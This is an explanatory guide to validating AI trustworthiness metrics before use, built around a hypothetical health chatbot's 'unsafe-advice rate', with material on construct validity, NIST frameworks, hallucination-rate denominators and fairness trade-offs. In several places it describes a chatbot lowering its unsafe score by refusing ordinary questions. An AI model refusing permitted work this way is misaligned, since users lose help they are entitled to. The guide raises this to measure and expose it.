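# Validating metrics for AI trustworthiness before they are used in evaluation

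## What it means for a trustworthiness metric to be valid

A trustworthiness metric is a rule that turns observations of an AI system into a score for a desired property, such as safety, fairness or privacy. Developers use these scores to compare versions of a system and to decide when to release one. A score can misrepresent the property it is named for, and metric validation checks whether it does before anyone relies on it. Most ideas about validation come from educational and psychological testing, where researchers have debated for a century what a test score shows about the person who took the test. AI researchers adopted these ideas much later.

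A hypothetical company has built a chatbot that answers the public's questions about health. Its testers held 400 test conversations with the chatbot, a grader labelled each one safe or unsafe, and the company calls the share labelled unsafe the "unsafe-advice rate". Somebody must now decide whether to base the release decision on that rate. Checking the arithmetic will not help, because the calculation can be correct even if the labels are wrong. The rate measures how often the grader labelled the testers' conversations unsafe, but the company wants to know whether the chatbot will give dangerous advice to people who are ill, frightened or vague about their symptoms.

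### From a characteristic to a score

A trustworthiness characteristic is a property that people want an AI system to have, such as safety. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven characteristics: safe, privacy-enhanced, fair with harmful bias managed, secure and resilient, explainable and interpretable, accountable and transparent, and valid and reliable. The last is the base on which the others rest. NIST is revising the framework, so the list may change.

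Evaluators cannot measure most trustworthiness characteristics as directly as a system's price or response time. NIST adopts a definition in which a safe system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. That definition covers everything the system might do under those conditions, but a tester sees only a sample. Transparency depends on what information reaches the people who deal with the system. Perceptions of fairness differ between cultures and can shift with the application. Some components are easier to measure, such as the false-positive rate on a set of labelled cases, but any problems with the labels affect that rate too.

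A construct is a property that somebody wants to measure but cannot observe directly. For the chatbot, "safety" is too broad to test, so the company narrows it to a construct such as the chatbot's tendency to give advice that would harm a person who followed it. Operationalisation is the step from that definition to a procedure that yields a number. Here the testers write test scenarios (described situations with a user, a task and conditions), hold the conversations, and pass them to the grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model. The metric, which comes last and is the simplest part, divides the number of unsafe labels by 400 to give the score. People often call the whole procedure, including its prompts, settings and grader, a "metric", but "measurement method" is a better name. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a metric, which people use to compare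 systems.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme from the social scientists Adcock and Collier with four levels: the background concept in all its meanings, the precise version that researchers adopt, the scoring procedure, and the scores. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) adds the claim that someone makes based on the score. In its example, GSM8K, a benchmark for multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The claim is that a model with a high score can reason in steps, which can be false even if every answer was graded correctly.

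*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this vocabulary to AI fairness. Jacobs and Wallach argue that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and its operationalisation as the same thing, and that many harms arise from mismatches between the two. Their clearest example is software that selects patients for extra care programmes. The developers reasonably assumed that patients with the greatest care needs would benefit most, but they used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Cost reflects a patient's access to care as well as their health. Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different past costs, and in one model analysed by researchers, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this, because the model would still have been predicting cost instead of need.

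Jacobs and Wallach also distinguish two kinds of disagreement about fairness that look alike. People who share one understanding of fairness may disagree about how to measure it. Often, though, people understand fairness differently, and then they are arguing about values even if they argue by proposing competing formulas. The chatbot's makers could confuse the two as well. If one reviewer counts it as unsafe when the chatbot fails to send a user with chest pain to hospital, and another counts only advice that is itself harmful, a larger test set will not settle their disagreement, because they mean different things by safety.

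### A score can be stable and wrong

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement under the same conditions gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score in a given way for a given use. Chehbouni and colleagues write that random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity.

Averaging repeated readings reduces random error but not bias. A single reading can be written as *x* = *t* + *b* + *e*, where *t* is the true value, *b* is a constant bias and *e* is a random error that averages out to zero. As the number of readings grows, their mean approaches *t* + *b*. This equals the true value if *b* is zero, as with a good ruler. Otherwise, more readings make the measurer more confident in a wrong number.

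Now suppose the chatbot's grader is a program that passes any conversation in which the chatbot recommends seeing a doctor. The score is perfectly reliable, because running the program again on the same 400 conversations will produce an identical unsafe-advice rate. But if the chatbot tells a user to double the dose of a painkiller and then see a doctor, the program labels the conversation safe, so the score does not accurately measure unsafe advice.

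The opposite fault, a score that changes when the thing it measures has not, is easier to notice. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 in one year and 96 in the next on a statistical model of "teacher effectiveness". Teaching rarely changes that fast, so the measurement was probably at fault. Their other example is the British benefits system Universal Credit, which added up a claimant's wages over a one-month window that began with the claim. Two monthly pay packets of £1,000 could fall in the same window and be counted as a monthly wage of £2,000. The developers might have caught the error before people lost their benefits if they had checked whether the measured income stayed the same when the window moved.

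### Validating the metric and validating the system

The words "valid" and "reliable" have more than one meaning in AI evaluation, which causes confusion. In the list of characteristics above, they describe the AI system. NIST takes its definition of validation from the quality-management standard ISO 9000:2015, which defines it as confirming, with objective evidence, that the requirements for a specific intended use have been met. Reliability in that list means that a system works as required, without failure, for a stated period under stated conditions. Validation has the same meaning in TEVV, the US government's collective name for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

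Validating a metric is different from validating the system it measures. Validating the chatbot means checking whether it meets the needs of the people who will ask it health questions, whereas the unsafe-advice rate is valid if it supports conclusions about unsafe advice. A well-validated rate may show that the chatbot is dangerous, or the chatbot may be harmless even though the rate is worthless. This distinction matters most when a company submits a low rate as its "objective evidence" in validating the system without ever having examined the rate, because its conclusion about the chatbot is then no more reliable than the grader's labels.

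### Kinds of validity evidence

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity, which is validity for the claim that a score reflects the construct it names. Five of them do most of the work for a metric like the chatbot's:

- Content: do the test conversations and grading rules cover all that the construct includes, and leave out what it does not?
- Convergent: does the rate agree with other measures of unsafe advice that have already earned trust?
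- Discriminant: does the rate stay independent of things it should not measure, such as the length or politeness of the replies?
- Predictive: does the rate forecast related facts that did not go into it, such as reports of harm after release?
- Consequential: what happens once people act on the rate, for instance if developers lower it by making the chatbot refuse ordinary questions?

Agreement between measures is weaker evidence of validity when the measures share a flaw. COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest as reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach point out that its scores would probably correlate well with those of other programs that do the same. That correlation would not reveal that some crimes never lead to an arrest and some people who are arrested are innocent.

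Such evidence can expose two main kinds of fault. *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 article by Messick that shaped the modern theory, calls them construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow, for example if the 400 conversations contain no questions about children's doses. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the score, as when a grader marks down clumsy English. Messick held that both occur in every assessment, so the company should expect some of each and judge whether there is enough to change the decision.

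### A judgement about scores or a fact about a test

People disagree about what validity is. Messick defines it as an overall judgement of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions people base on scores. A score's meaning depends on who responds and in what setting, as well as on the test, so validity is not a property of the test alone and has to be reassessed when the respondents or setting change. Messick applied this principle to scores for objects and institutions as well as people, so extending it to software is a small step.

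*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, issued jointly by the American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME), also ties validity to use. The 2014 edition treats validity as a property of how scores are interpreted "for proposed uses of tests". On this view, the same unsafe-advice rate could be valid for choosing between two drafts of the chatbot but invalid for approving its release to patients. A metric's context of use is the set of systems, scenarios and decisions for which it is approved.

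Some on this side object to joining interpretation and use. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that what a score means and whether its use is justified are separate questions, and that evidence on one cannot replace evidence on the other. Strong evidence that a biology exam covers the syllabus supports reading its scores as knowledge of biology, but it does not show that a school should withhold diplomas from those who fail. Cizek adds that nobody has ever produced the single integrated judgement that Messick's definition calls for. Shepard (2016) defends the joint definition on the grounds that people design a test for a purpose, so research on its validity must ask whether it is adequate for that purpose. For the chatbot, Cizek's split seems the better way to organise the work, since clinicians can say what the rate means and managers are responsible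 for the release. But Shepard is right that it is hard to establish what a score means without knowing its use, since advice that is safe for a pharmacist may be unsafe for a worried parent.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues for a rival position, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the outcomes of the measurement. Borsboom's doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, sets out the reasoning at length. "If something does not exist, then one cannot measure it." If it exists but has no effect on the outcome, then the test measures something else or nothing. On this account, the mainstream view confuses whether a test is valid with how people find out whether it is. For example, thermometers responded to heat before anyone had gathered evidence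 that they did.

Most testing specialists would reject several consequences of this definition. Validity becomes an all-or-nothing property of the test, and unreliability and bias no longer bear on it directly. Borsboom uses "valid" only for whether a test measures the right attribute at all, and leaves the question of how well it does so to the technical literature. A valid test can therefore measure poorly. The grader that is fooled by "see a doctor" might still be valid, provided that real differences in the safety of advice cause some of the differences in its scores. A company that accepted this definition would need to establish much more than validity before releasing a system.

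The causal view is useful in AI evaluation because it requires someone to say what in the system is supposed to change the score. Without such an account, people can easily build a score, find that it correlates with other scores, and give it an impressive name. The view's weakness is that a causal claim about something unobservable also needs evidence, much of which will be of the kinds listed above. The causal view also has little to offer for scores that people find useful without believing that they track one real thing. For example, a customer-satisfaction survey can help a shop improve its service even if "satisfaction" is only a loose name for several different reactions.

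### What this means for the word "trustworthiness"

The Messick view allows a trustworthiness score, but whoever proposes one must state how to read it and what decision it will serve, and then support every part of that reading. Trustworthiness is a broad term, so this is a heavy burden, requiring evidence on each characteristic the score covers and a defence of the way it combines them. NIST describes trustworthiness as a social concept that is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". This counts against a plain average, because a very secure chatbot that gives dangerous advice could still average fairly well.

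Under the causal view, a trustworthiness score can be valid only if there is a single attribute for it to measure, and there is some reason to doubt that there is. NIST warns that the characteristics of trustworthiness often trade off against one another. For example, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse. Properties that trade off in this way are unlikely to be effects of a single underlying quality. Researchers also disagree about where the attribute would be found. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang et al., 2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, notes that some researchers treat trustworthiness as an objective attribute of the system and others as a perception held by the person who trusts it. If it is a perception, 400 graded conversations are the wrong instrument, and a survey of users would be closer. If it is a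 bundle of properties that somebody has put together, a trustworthiness score is an index, which may be useful but is not a measurement in Borsboom's sense.

Both views favour narrower names for metrics. A chatbot with fixed settings plausibly has a tendency to give harmful advice to a given kind of user, and its engineers can change that tendency by retraining and check whether the measured rate changes too. This narrow construct is also easier to support with evidence on the Messick view, because clinicians can describe in some detail what it includes.

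AI researchers who write about measurement have mostly sided with Messick. Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as always a matter of degree, and Bean and colleagues define it as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about its target. On these terms, the chatbot's maker has to say what it takes the unsafe-advice rate to mean, for which users, and how much it is prepared to risk on that interpretation, rather than ask only whether the rate is valid.

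## Choosing a metric and defining what it measures

Before validating the unsafe-advice rate, evaluators have to choose it over the alternatives and define what it should measure. This takes five steps: stating the decision the score will inform, defining the construct and what it excludes, listing candidate metrics, comparing them on stated criteria, and recording what the choice leaves out.

No source covers all five steps in detail. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) covers defining the construct in the most depth. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the most useful for comparing candidates. Government AI institutes from ten members completed it in July 2026. The NIST framework covers the record best. Its section on measurement opens with two outcomes, Measure 1.1 and Measure 1.2, and NIST's *Measure*, part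 of the framework's online Playbook, suggests actions for each.

### Starting from the decision

The International Network tells evaluators to establish first why they are evaluating, because the purpose affects which tests they pick and how they score and report them. The French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security is more specific. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), it advises evaluators to be clear about what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. The last of these is the hardest to answer honestly. If the chatbot's managers would release it whatever the unsafe-advice rate turned out to be, the company has no use for a better metric.

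The decision also narrows the choice of metric. The International Network gives the example of software that screens job applicants. An employer who fears missing strong candidates should look at recall, the share of all strong candidates that the software picks, while one who is short of time for interviews should look at precision, the share of the software's picks who are strong. The same program can have high recall and low precision. An average suits a question about typical performance, and a worst-case figure suits a question about risk. For the chatbot, a release decision probably also needs the rate for the worst-served group of users, which a good average can hide.

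### From a broad concept to a definition

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observes, in an article reprinted in Quality Digest, that many current evaluations do not state precisely what they measured. Wallach and colleagues trace this problem to a missing step, arguing that AI researchers often go straight from a background concept to measurement instruments without explicitly defining the concept. They name the processes that connect Adcock and Collier's four levels (background concept, explicit definition, measurement instruments and scores). *Systematisation* turns the background concept into an explicit definition, *operationalisation* turns the definition into instruments, and *application* uses the instruments to produce scores. *Interrogation* checks the validity of the results, after which evaluators may return to any earlier level.

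Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every social group and every meaning of "demeaning". The evaluators first select some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and adopt a general definition, such as text that threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Instances of that can't be counted yet, so the evaluators turn to research in social psychology and linguistics for observable patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, a variable whose value is the number of times the pattern occurs in an output. To complete the definition, the evaluators specify a rule for combining the indicators, which in this case is to add them up.

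The evaluators wait until then to choose labellers, write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and run pilots. They also have to specify the population of outputs they want to study and how they will sample from it, since this determines how far the scores generalise.

Keeping the definition separate lets people who could never inspect a classifier argue about a list of patterns. In the example, a colleague might notice that the list omits common slurs, and people with disabilities might object that it omits calling them "inspirational". When evaluators skip this step, the same choices still get made, but others can't see them. StereoSet, a widely used benchmark for stereotyping, defines a stereotype only in general terms, so the crowdworkers who helped build it had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation counts as one.

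Like "text that threatens people's dignity", the health chatbot's "advice that would harm a person who followed it" still needs indicators. Clinicians might propose three: a dose above the safe limit, a dangerous combination of medicines, and reassurance for someone with the symptoms of an emergency. The rule for combining these indicators also matters. If the company adds up faults, a conversation with three of them counts three times, which suits engineers who want to know how much there is to fix. The company's percentage instead counts a conversation as unsafe once if it has any fault, which suits managers who want to know how many users are at risk.

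The definition should also state what it excludes. The International Network asks evaluators to specify the scope, acknowledge what they have left out, and measure any sub-components separately so that one does not distort another. The company could reasonably exclude rudeness, breaches of privacy and advice that is useless but harmless. Whether to exclude refusals is harder to decide, because of the disagreement over whether failing to send a user with chest pain to hospital counts as unsafe. The company should decide this in writing before grading starts, or graders will settle it differently.

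Small choices in how a metric is defined can change a score considerably. Wallach and colleagues describe this problem for "regurgitation", in which a model reproduces pieces of its training data. Evaluators have to decide whether a match must be 30 tokens (short fragments of text) long or 50, and whether a translation counts. These decisions may matter a great deal in disputes over copyright and privacy.

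Wallach and colleagues support the extra step with argument and worked examples, but give no experimental evidence that it produces better metrics. They concede that it would take a lot of work, and that in practice evaluators will go back and revise the definition because of cost and feasibility. The argument still seems sound for a construct as contested as safety, but it is weaker for something like response time, where the definition and the procedure are nearly the same.

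A written definition also helps prevent people from confusing a construct with its operationalisation, which Jacobs and Wallach warn about. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) add in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that people who confuse a criterion with its metric can no longer assess whether the metric is appropriate.

### Listing the candidates

The International Network suggests beginning with a survey of public benchmarks, many of which come ready to run in evaluation software such as Inspect and Moonshot. NIST's online Metrology Center is another place to look. It is a catalogue of roughly 150 metrics and measurement methods, which NIST has matched to the trustworthiness characteristics in its framework. (Readers who search for it may need to try "SI" as well as "AI", since NIST is adding the term "super intelligence" to its pages under an executive order of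 September 2026.)

An entry in the Center gives a name, a one- or two-sentence "applied definition", the characteristics and lifecycle stages it applies to, its main use in testing, references and sometimes software tools. For example, the entry for the full false refusal rate defines it as the percentage of safe prompts that models completely refuse, lists it under "Safe", and cites one paper. No field gives evidence of reliability or validity, or the conditions under which anyone has checked the metric. Readers have to look for this information in the references and may not find it.

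Anyone can propose an entry by submitting a pull request (a suggested change on the code-sharing site GitHub) with one file that describes one metric or method. Following an online guide takes about half an hour and requires no programming. Reviewers discuss the proposal publicly on the same page, and NIST then considers accepted submissions for publication. NIST says the process is new and expects to refine it.

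Public review of this sort can improve a vague definition, but it does not test whether a score tracks the property it is meant to measure. NIST states that inclusion "does not constitute NIST endorsement, validation, or determination of suitability", and it supplies the information "as is", with no warranty of accuracy or fitness for a particular purpose. The catalogue includes CrowS-Pairs, a stereotyping benchmark with well-documented faults. So the chatbot's maker can use the Center to find candidate metrics, but it cannot offer a listing as evidence that a metric is valid.

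The Center would also help this company only partly. Under "Safe" the company would find the refusal rate, the compliance rate, a toxicity score and general safety benchmarks such as AILuminate, none of which specifically counts harmful health advice. The refusal rate is the percentage of prompts that a model refuses, so a high rate could mean that the model is careful or that it is useless, depending on which prompts it refused.

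### Reading the formula instead of the name

A metric's name does not reliably indicate what it measures. The Metrology Center has two entries for "attack success rate". The privacy entry defines it as the fraction of cases in which an attacker correctly links a person to their identity or sensitive attributes, while the security entry defines it as the percentage of adversarial inputs that the system misclassifies. A company that reported an attack success rate of 5% would have to specify which definition it used.

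A harder case is the "hallucination rate" published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Most people would take the name to mean the share of a model's answers that are false. The firm instead divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, which includes those it declined:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + declined)

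Suppose we ask two models 100 questions each. Model A answers 80 correctly and 12 incorrectly, and declines 8. Model B answers 40 correctly and 6 incorrectly, and declines 54.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 12 of 20 (60%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Errors among attempted answers | 12 of 92 (13%) | 6 of 46 (13%) |
| Errors among all questions | 12 of 100 (12%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
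| Correct answers | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

In the first row, model A looks six times worse. In the second, the models are equally reliable when they answer. Both figures are correct. The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not have the right answer. That is useful to know, but "guessing rate" would have been a better name.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose that model A now correctly answers the 8 questions it used to decline, so it has 88 right, 12 wrong and none declined. It is more useful and makes no more errors than before, yet its hallucination rate has risen from 60% to 100%. Anyone who used the rate to choose between the two versions would pick the worse one.

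The unsafe-advice rate also has a denominator problem, because it divides by all 400 conversations, including any in which the chatbot refused to help. If engineers made the chatbot refuse half of all questions at random, and graders counted refusals as safe, the rate would fall by about half, although the chatbot's remaining advice would be no safer. Dividing by only the conversations in which the chatbot gave advice would remove this effect. But the original rate is closer to the risk per user who asks a question, which the company may also want to know. Reporting the number of refusals alongside the rate would let readers calculate both.

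### Comparing the candidates

Once the company knows what each candidate metric counts, it can compare them. The International Network proposes that evaluators document what each benchmark claims to measure and how well its construction and past use support that claim, reading some of the test items if they can. Evaluators would then record whether the benchmark measures the construct directly, measures something related, or predicts an outcome of interest. If it measures something related, they need an argument, from experts or from known patterns of use, for why the relationship should hold.

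Several criteria are more practical. A test that is too easy or too hard cannot separate good systems from bad ones. Evaluators call a test "saturated" when the leading models all score too highly to tell apart. More items give more statistical power, and more varied items reduce the risk that a quirk shared by many of them drives the result. If a model saw the items in training, its score may be too high. The choice also depends on cost and on whether others have published results on the same test. A baseline, such as human performance, helps show whether a score is strong or poor. For the chatbot, the baseline could come from nurses on a telephone advice line responding to the same scenarios.

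Applied to the chatbot, the comparison might look like this:

| Candidate | What it counts | Relation to harmful advice | Main weakness for a release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-advice rate | Test conversations that a grader labels unsafe | Direct | Depends on the grader and on the choice of scenarios |
| Refusal rate | Prompts that the chatbot refuses | Related, loosely | Rises when the chatbot refuses harmless questions |
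| Medical exam score | Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Related | Exam questions are clear and complete, and users' questions often are not |
| Harm reports from a pilot | Reports by users or clinicians | An outcome | Arrive late and miss harms that nobody reports |

By these criteria, the unsafe-advice rate is a reasonable main metric because it is the only direct measure available before release. The company might add the false refusal rate as a check, since the easiest way to lower the unsafe-advice rate is to refuse more questions. The pilot would be too slow for the initial decision, but its reports could later help show whether the unsafe-advice rate predicts anything.

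The Network's document does not quite fit this case. It covers existing automated tests, mostly of capability (what a model is able to do). It leaves out tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way) and the building of new tests. The company built its own test, and the unsafe-advice rate measures propensity. Most of the criteria still apply, but difficulty needs some adapting. Here, a test is too easy if its scenarios are so bland that no chatbot would ever respond dangerously, because the company would learn nothing from the results.

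The International Network also warns that once evaluators decide to automate grading, they tend to drift towards constructs that a machine can score easily and away from the ones they care about. The grader that passes any conversation recommending a doctor is an extreme case. The Network therefore wants evaluators to treat automation as an explicit design decision rather than a default.

### When sound metrics conflict

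Sometimes two metrics pass these tests and still disagree, and no further evidence will show which is right. The best-known case is the dispute over whether the COMPAS reoffending scores were fair, in which both sides made correct claims. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants reoffended in each.

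Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let PPV be the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk. For any group, these are tied together:

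FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only the first term on the right can differ between them, so their false positive rates must differ whenever their base rates do. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal PPV and FNR, the false positive rate for black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

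*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that express a probability. Calibration within groups requires, for example, that about 80% of the people in each group who receive a score of 80% have the property being predicted. Balance requires that people who have the property receive the same average score in both groups, and that people who lack it do too. A method can meet all of these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

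As an example of this conflict, suppose the health chatbot flags users who are likely to need urgent care. It estimates that flagged users have an 80% chance of needing it and everyone else has a 20% chance, and these estimates are accurate for both older and younger users.

| | Older users | Younger users |
|---|---|---|
| Need urgent care | 50 of 100 | 32 of 100 |
| Flagged users who need it | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
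| Unflagged users who need it | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Urgent cases missed | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| False alarms among non-urgent users | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

The flag is perfectly calibrated, so a doctor who sees it can treat it the same way whatever the patient's age. But the chatbot misses half of the younger users who need urgent care and only a fifth of the older ones. If the engineers retuned it for younger users so that both error rates matched those for older users, at 20%, it would catch about 26 of the 32 urgent cases and raise about 14 false alarms. Only about 65% of its flags for younger users would be right, compared with 80% for older users.

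Choosing between these versions means deciding which errors matter more. Chouldechova writes that fairness "is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the choice depends partly on what happens to the people a tool flags. In sentencing, a high-risk rating can bring a harsher penalty, so a false alarm does the most direct harm. In programmes that offer support to people at high risk, the people the tool misses go without that support. The chatbot's flag is closer to an offer of support, which favours equalising missed cases, though it would mean more needless trips to hospital for younger users. A company could defend the other choice, but it could not defend presenting either one as the neutral, technical definition of fairness.

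This does not make the choice arbitrary. Better prediction also leaves fewer errors to divide between the two groups. The base rates need checking too, because they come from labels that may be biased, as rearrest data can be. If the true rates are closer together than the recorded ones, some of the apparent conflict comes from the data. The Metrology Center lists calibration and equalized odds (its name for equal error rates) in separate entries, neither of which mentions the conflict, so a company that picked both might spend months trying to satisfy them together.

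### Recording what the choice left out

Measure 1.1 in the NIST framework calls for organisations to select metrics for the most significant risks first, and to document any risks or characteristics that they will not or cannot measure. In the Playbook, NIST suggests recording the selection criteria, the metrics considered but not used, and the reasons for leaving a characteristic unmeasured. NIST plans to update the Playbook after it revises the framework. Its March 2026 slides, *Artificial Intelligence Update*, list removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change as part of that revision.

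For the chatbot, the record could fit on a page. It would include the release decision and the people responsible for it, the definition of harmful advice with its exclusions, and the table of candidate metrics with the reason for rejecting each one. It would also state that the unsafe-advice rate does not measure privacy or security, and whether the company will measure those another way or has decided not to, because a reader who sees only a low rate could easily assume that somebody had checked them too.

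The company should write this page before it sees any scores. The International Network describes preregistration, in which researchers agree on their objectives and approach before collecting data, as best practice for AI evaluations. If the developers of the two models above chose their metrics after seeing the results, model A's developer could truthfully advertise 80% correct answers and model B's a hallucination rate of 10%, and each could make its own model look like the better one.

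Under Measure 1.2, organisations should keep reassessing whether their metrics are appropriate, using reports of errors and of effects on the people concerned. NIST's Playbook also recommends assessing the external validity of all measurements, meaning how far results from one setting hold in another, and developing new metrics when the existing ones prove insufficient. If harm reports accumulate after release while the unsafe-advice rate stays low, the company can return to its list of rejected candidates and check whether its reasons for rejecting them still hold.

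## Tying the metric to test scenarios

The unsafe-advice rate depends on what the testers ask as well as on how the company defines unsafe advice. The chatbot's 400 test conversations fall into four scenario families of 100 each: questions about doses, questions about symptoms, general wellness questions, and messages from people in a crisis, such as those thinking of harming themselves. Suppose that, over an unlimited number of conversations, the chatbot would give unsafe advice in 12% of those about doses, 4% about symptoms, 0.4% about wellness and 18% involving crises. The plain average is 8.6%. But the company expects most real users to ask about wellness and very few to be in crisis. Weighting each family by its expected use gives a rate of 3.5%, with the same chatbot, grader and definition of unsafe advice.

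### Deriving scenarios from intended use

A test scenario needs to specify a context as well as a topic. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition of context from the usability standard ISO 9241-11. The definition covers the users, their goals, tasks and resources, and the technical, physical, social and organisational environment. Testers can specify each of these. In one scenario about medicine doses, for example, a parent wants to bring down a toddler's fever, asks how much medicine to give, has only adult tablets in the house, and is typing on a phone at three in the morning.

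The details of a scenario can change the right answer. A tester will tend to state the child's weight and the name of the medicine because the question seems incomplete without them, but a tired parent may leave out both. A safe chatbot then has to ask for them. If all 100 dose conversations began with complete information, they would not test whether the chatbot asks for what is missing.

People will also use the chatbot in ways the company did not intend. The company may not have meant it to serve people in crisis, and its terms of service may say so, but some of them will write to it anyway. The company should draw test scenarios from the use it expects, including use it does not want.

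Testers who write scenarios one at a time can easily miss a whole area of the subject. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Kumar, 2026) proposes mapping the subject first, because Kumar thinks unclear test coverage makes evaluations less rigorous. The method uses two ontologies, which are structured maps of concepts and the relations between them. One describes the domain (what to test) and the other describes the evaluation process (how to test it), and evaluators can trace each failure to a place on the map. For the chatbot, a domain map would link medicines to ages, illnesses and other medicines, and evaluators might notice from it that no scenario involves a pregnant user. Clinicians would still have to judge whether that gap matters more than the hundreds of others on a map of medicine.

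NIST is developing a more general procedure, the TEVV-Athlon framework. The draft, which NIST (2026) opened for comment from 7 August to 6 October, sets out a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's own risks and objectives. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2026) describes the framework's evaluations as built from "Events" and "Tools" that collect data across chosen measurement domains, called "Blocks".

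### Mapping each test item to the construct

Once the scenarios exist, someone has to check them against the definition of harmful advice. The clinicians proposed three indicators: a dose above the safe limit, a dangerous combination of medicines, and reassurance for someone with the symptoms of an emergency. For each conversation, the testers can record which of these faults it gives the chatbot a real opportunity to commit. Suppose they assign each conversation to the indicator it mainly tests, with this result:

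| Family | Dose above limit | Dangerous combination | False reassurance | No indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Symptoms | 0 | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| Wellness | 20 | 5 | 15 | 60 |
| Crisis | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 110 | 20 | 140 | 130 |

Only 20 of the 400 conversations test for dangerous combinations, so even if the chatbot missed nearly all of them, the overall rate would barely change. Messick calls this problem construct underrepresentation, and the remedy is to write more scenarios that include dangerous combinations.

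The definition is too narrow for the 70 crisis conversations in the last column. Someone who writes that they want to die may have no symptoms and ask about no medicine, so none of the three indicators covers a harmful reply to them. The clinicians need to add a fourth indicator, such as failing to direct a person at risk of self-harm to urgent help. Until they do, graders will label these conversations by their own ideas of safety.

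The 60 wellness conversations without an indicator are probably fine. Most questions about sleep or diet give a chatbot little chance to do harm, and a test without them would overstate the risk to the average user. So an empty cell or an unmapped item is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't always need fixing.

It helps if the people who match scenarios to indicators did not write the scenarios. For a medical chatbot, clinicians who see only the conversations and the list of indicators can say which indicator each conversation tests, and point out questions they would expect from patients but do not find. If they cannot tell which indicator a conversation tests, it may be testing something other than safe advice, such as whether the chatbot can understand misspelled words.

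Each scenario also needs a statement of what counts as passing it. Schwartz and colleagues use "test packets", which list the outcomes an application may and may not produce. In the chatbot's fever scenario, a test packet would prohibit giving an adult dose and permit giving the dose on a children's product label. When the company lists permitted outcomes, it must decide how to treat a refusal. In the NIST pilot that used these packets, both withholding permitted information and releasing prohibited information violated the guardrails. A single count of violations then mixes dangerous answers with overcautious ones, so the company should record the two separately.

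### Weighting by real use

The plain average of 8.6% is the unsafe rate for an imaginary population in which a quarter of all users are in crisis. To estimate the rate for real users, the company multiplies each family's rate by its share of expected use and adds up the results:

weighted rate = (0.10 × 12%) + (0.30 × 4%) + (0.55 × 0.4%) + (0.05 × 18%) = 3.5%

| Family | Unsafe rate | Share of real use | Unsafe conversations per 10,000 |
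|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | 12% | 10% | 120 |
| Symptoms | 4% | 30% | 120 |
| Wellness | 0.4% | 55% | 22 |
| Crisis | 18% | 5% | 90 |
| All | 3.5% | 100% | 352 |

Crisis conversations are a twentieth of all use but about a quarter of the unsafe conversations. The overall rate of 3.5% doesn't show this, so the company should publish the rates for the four families next to it.

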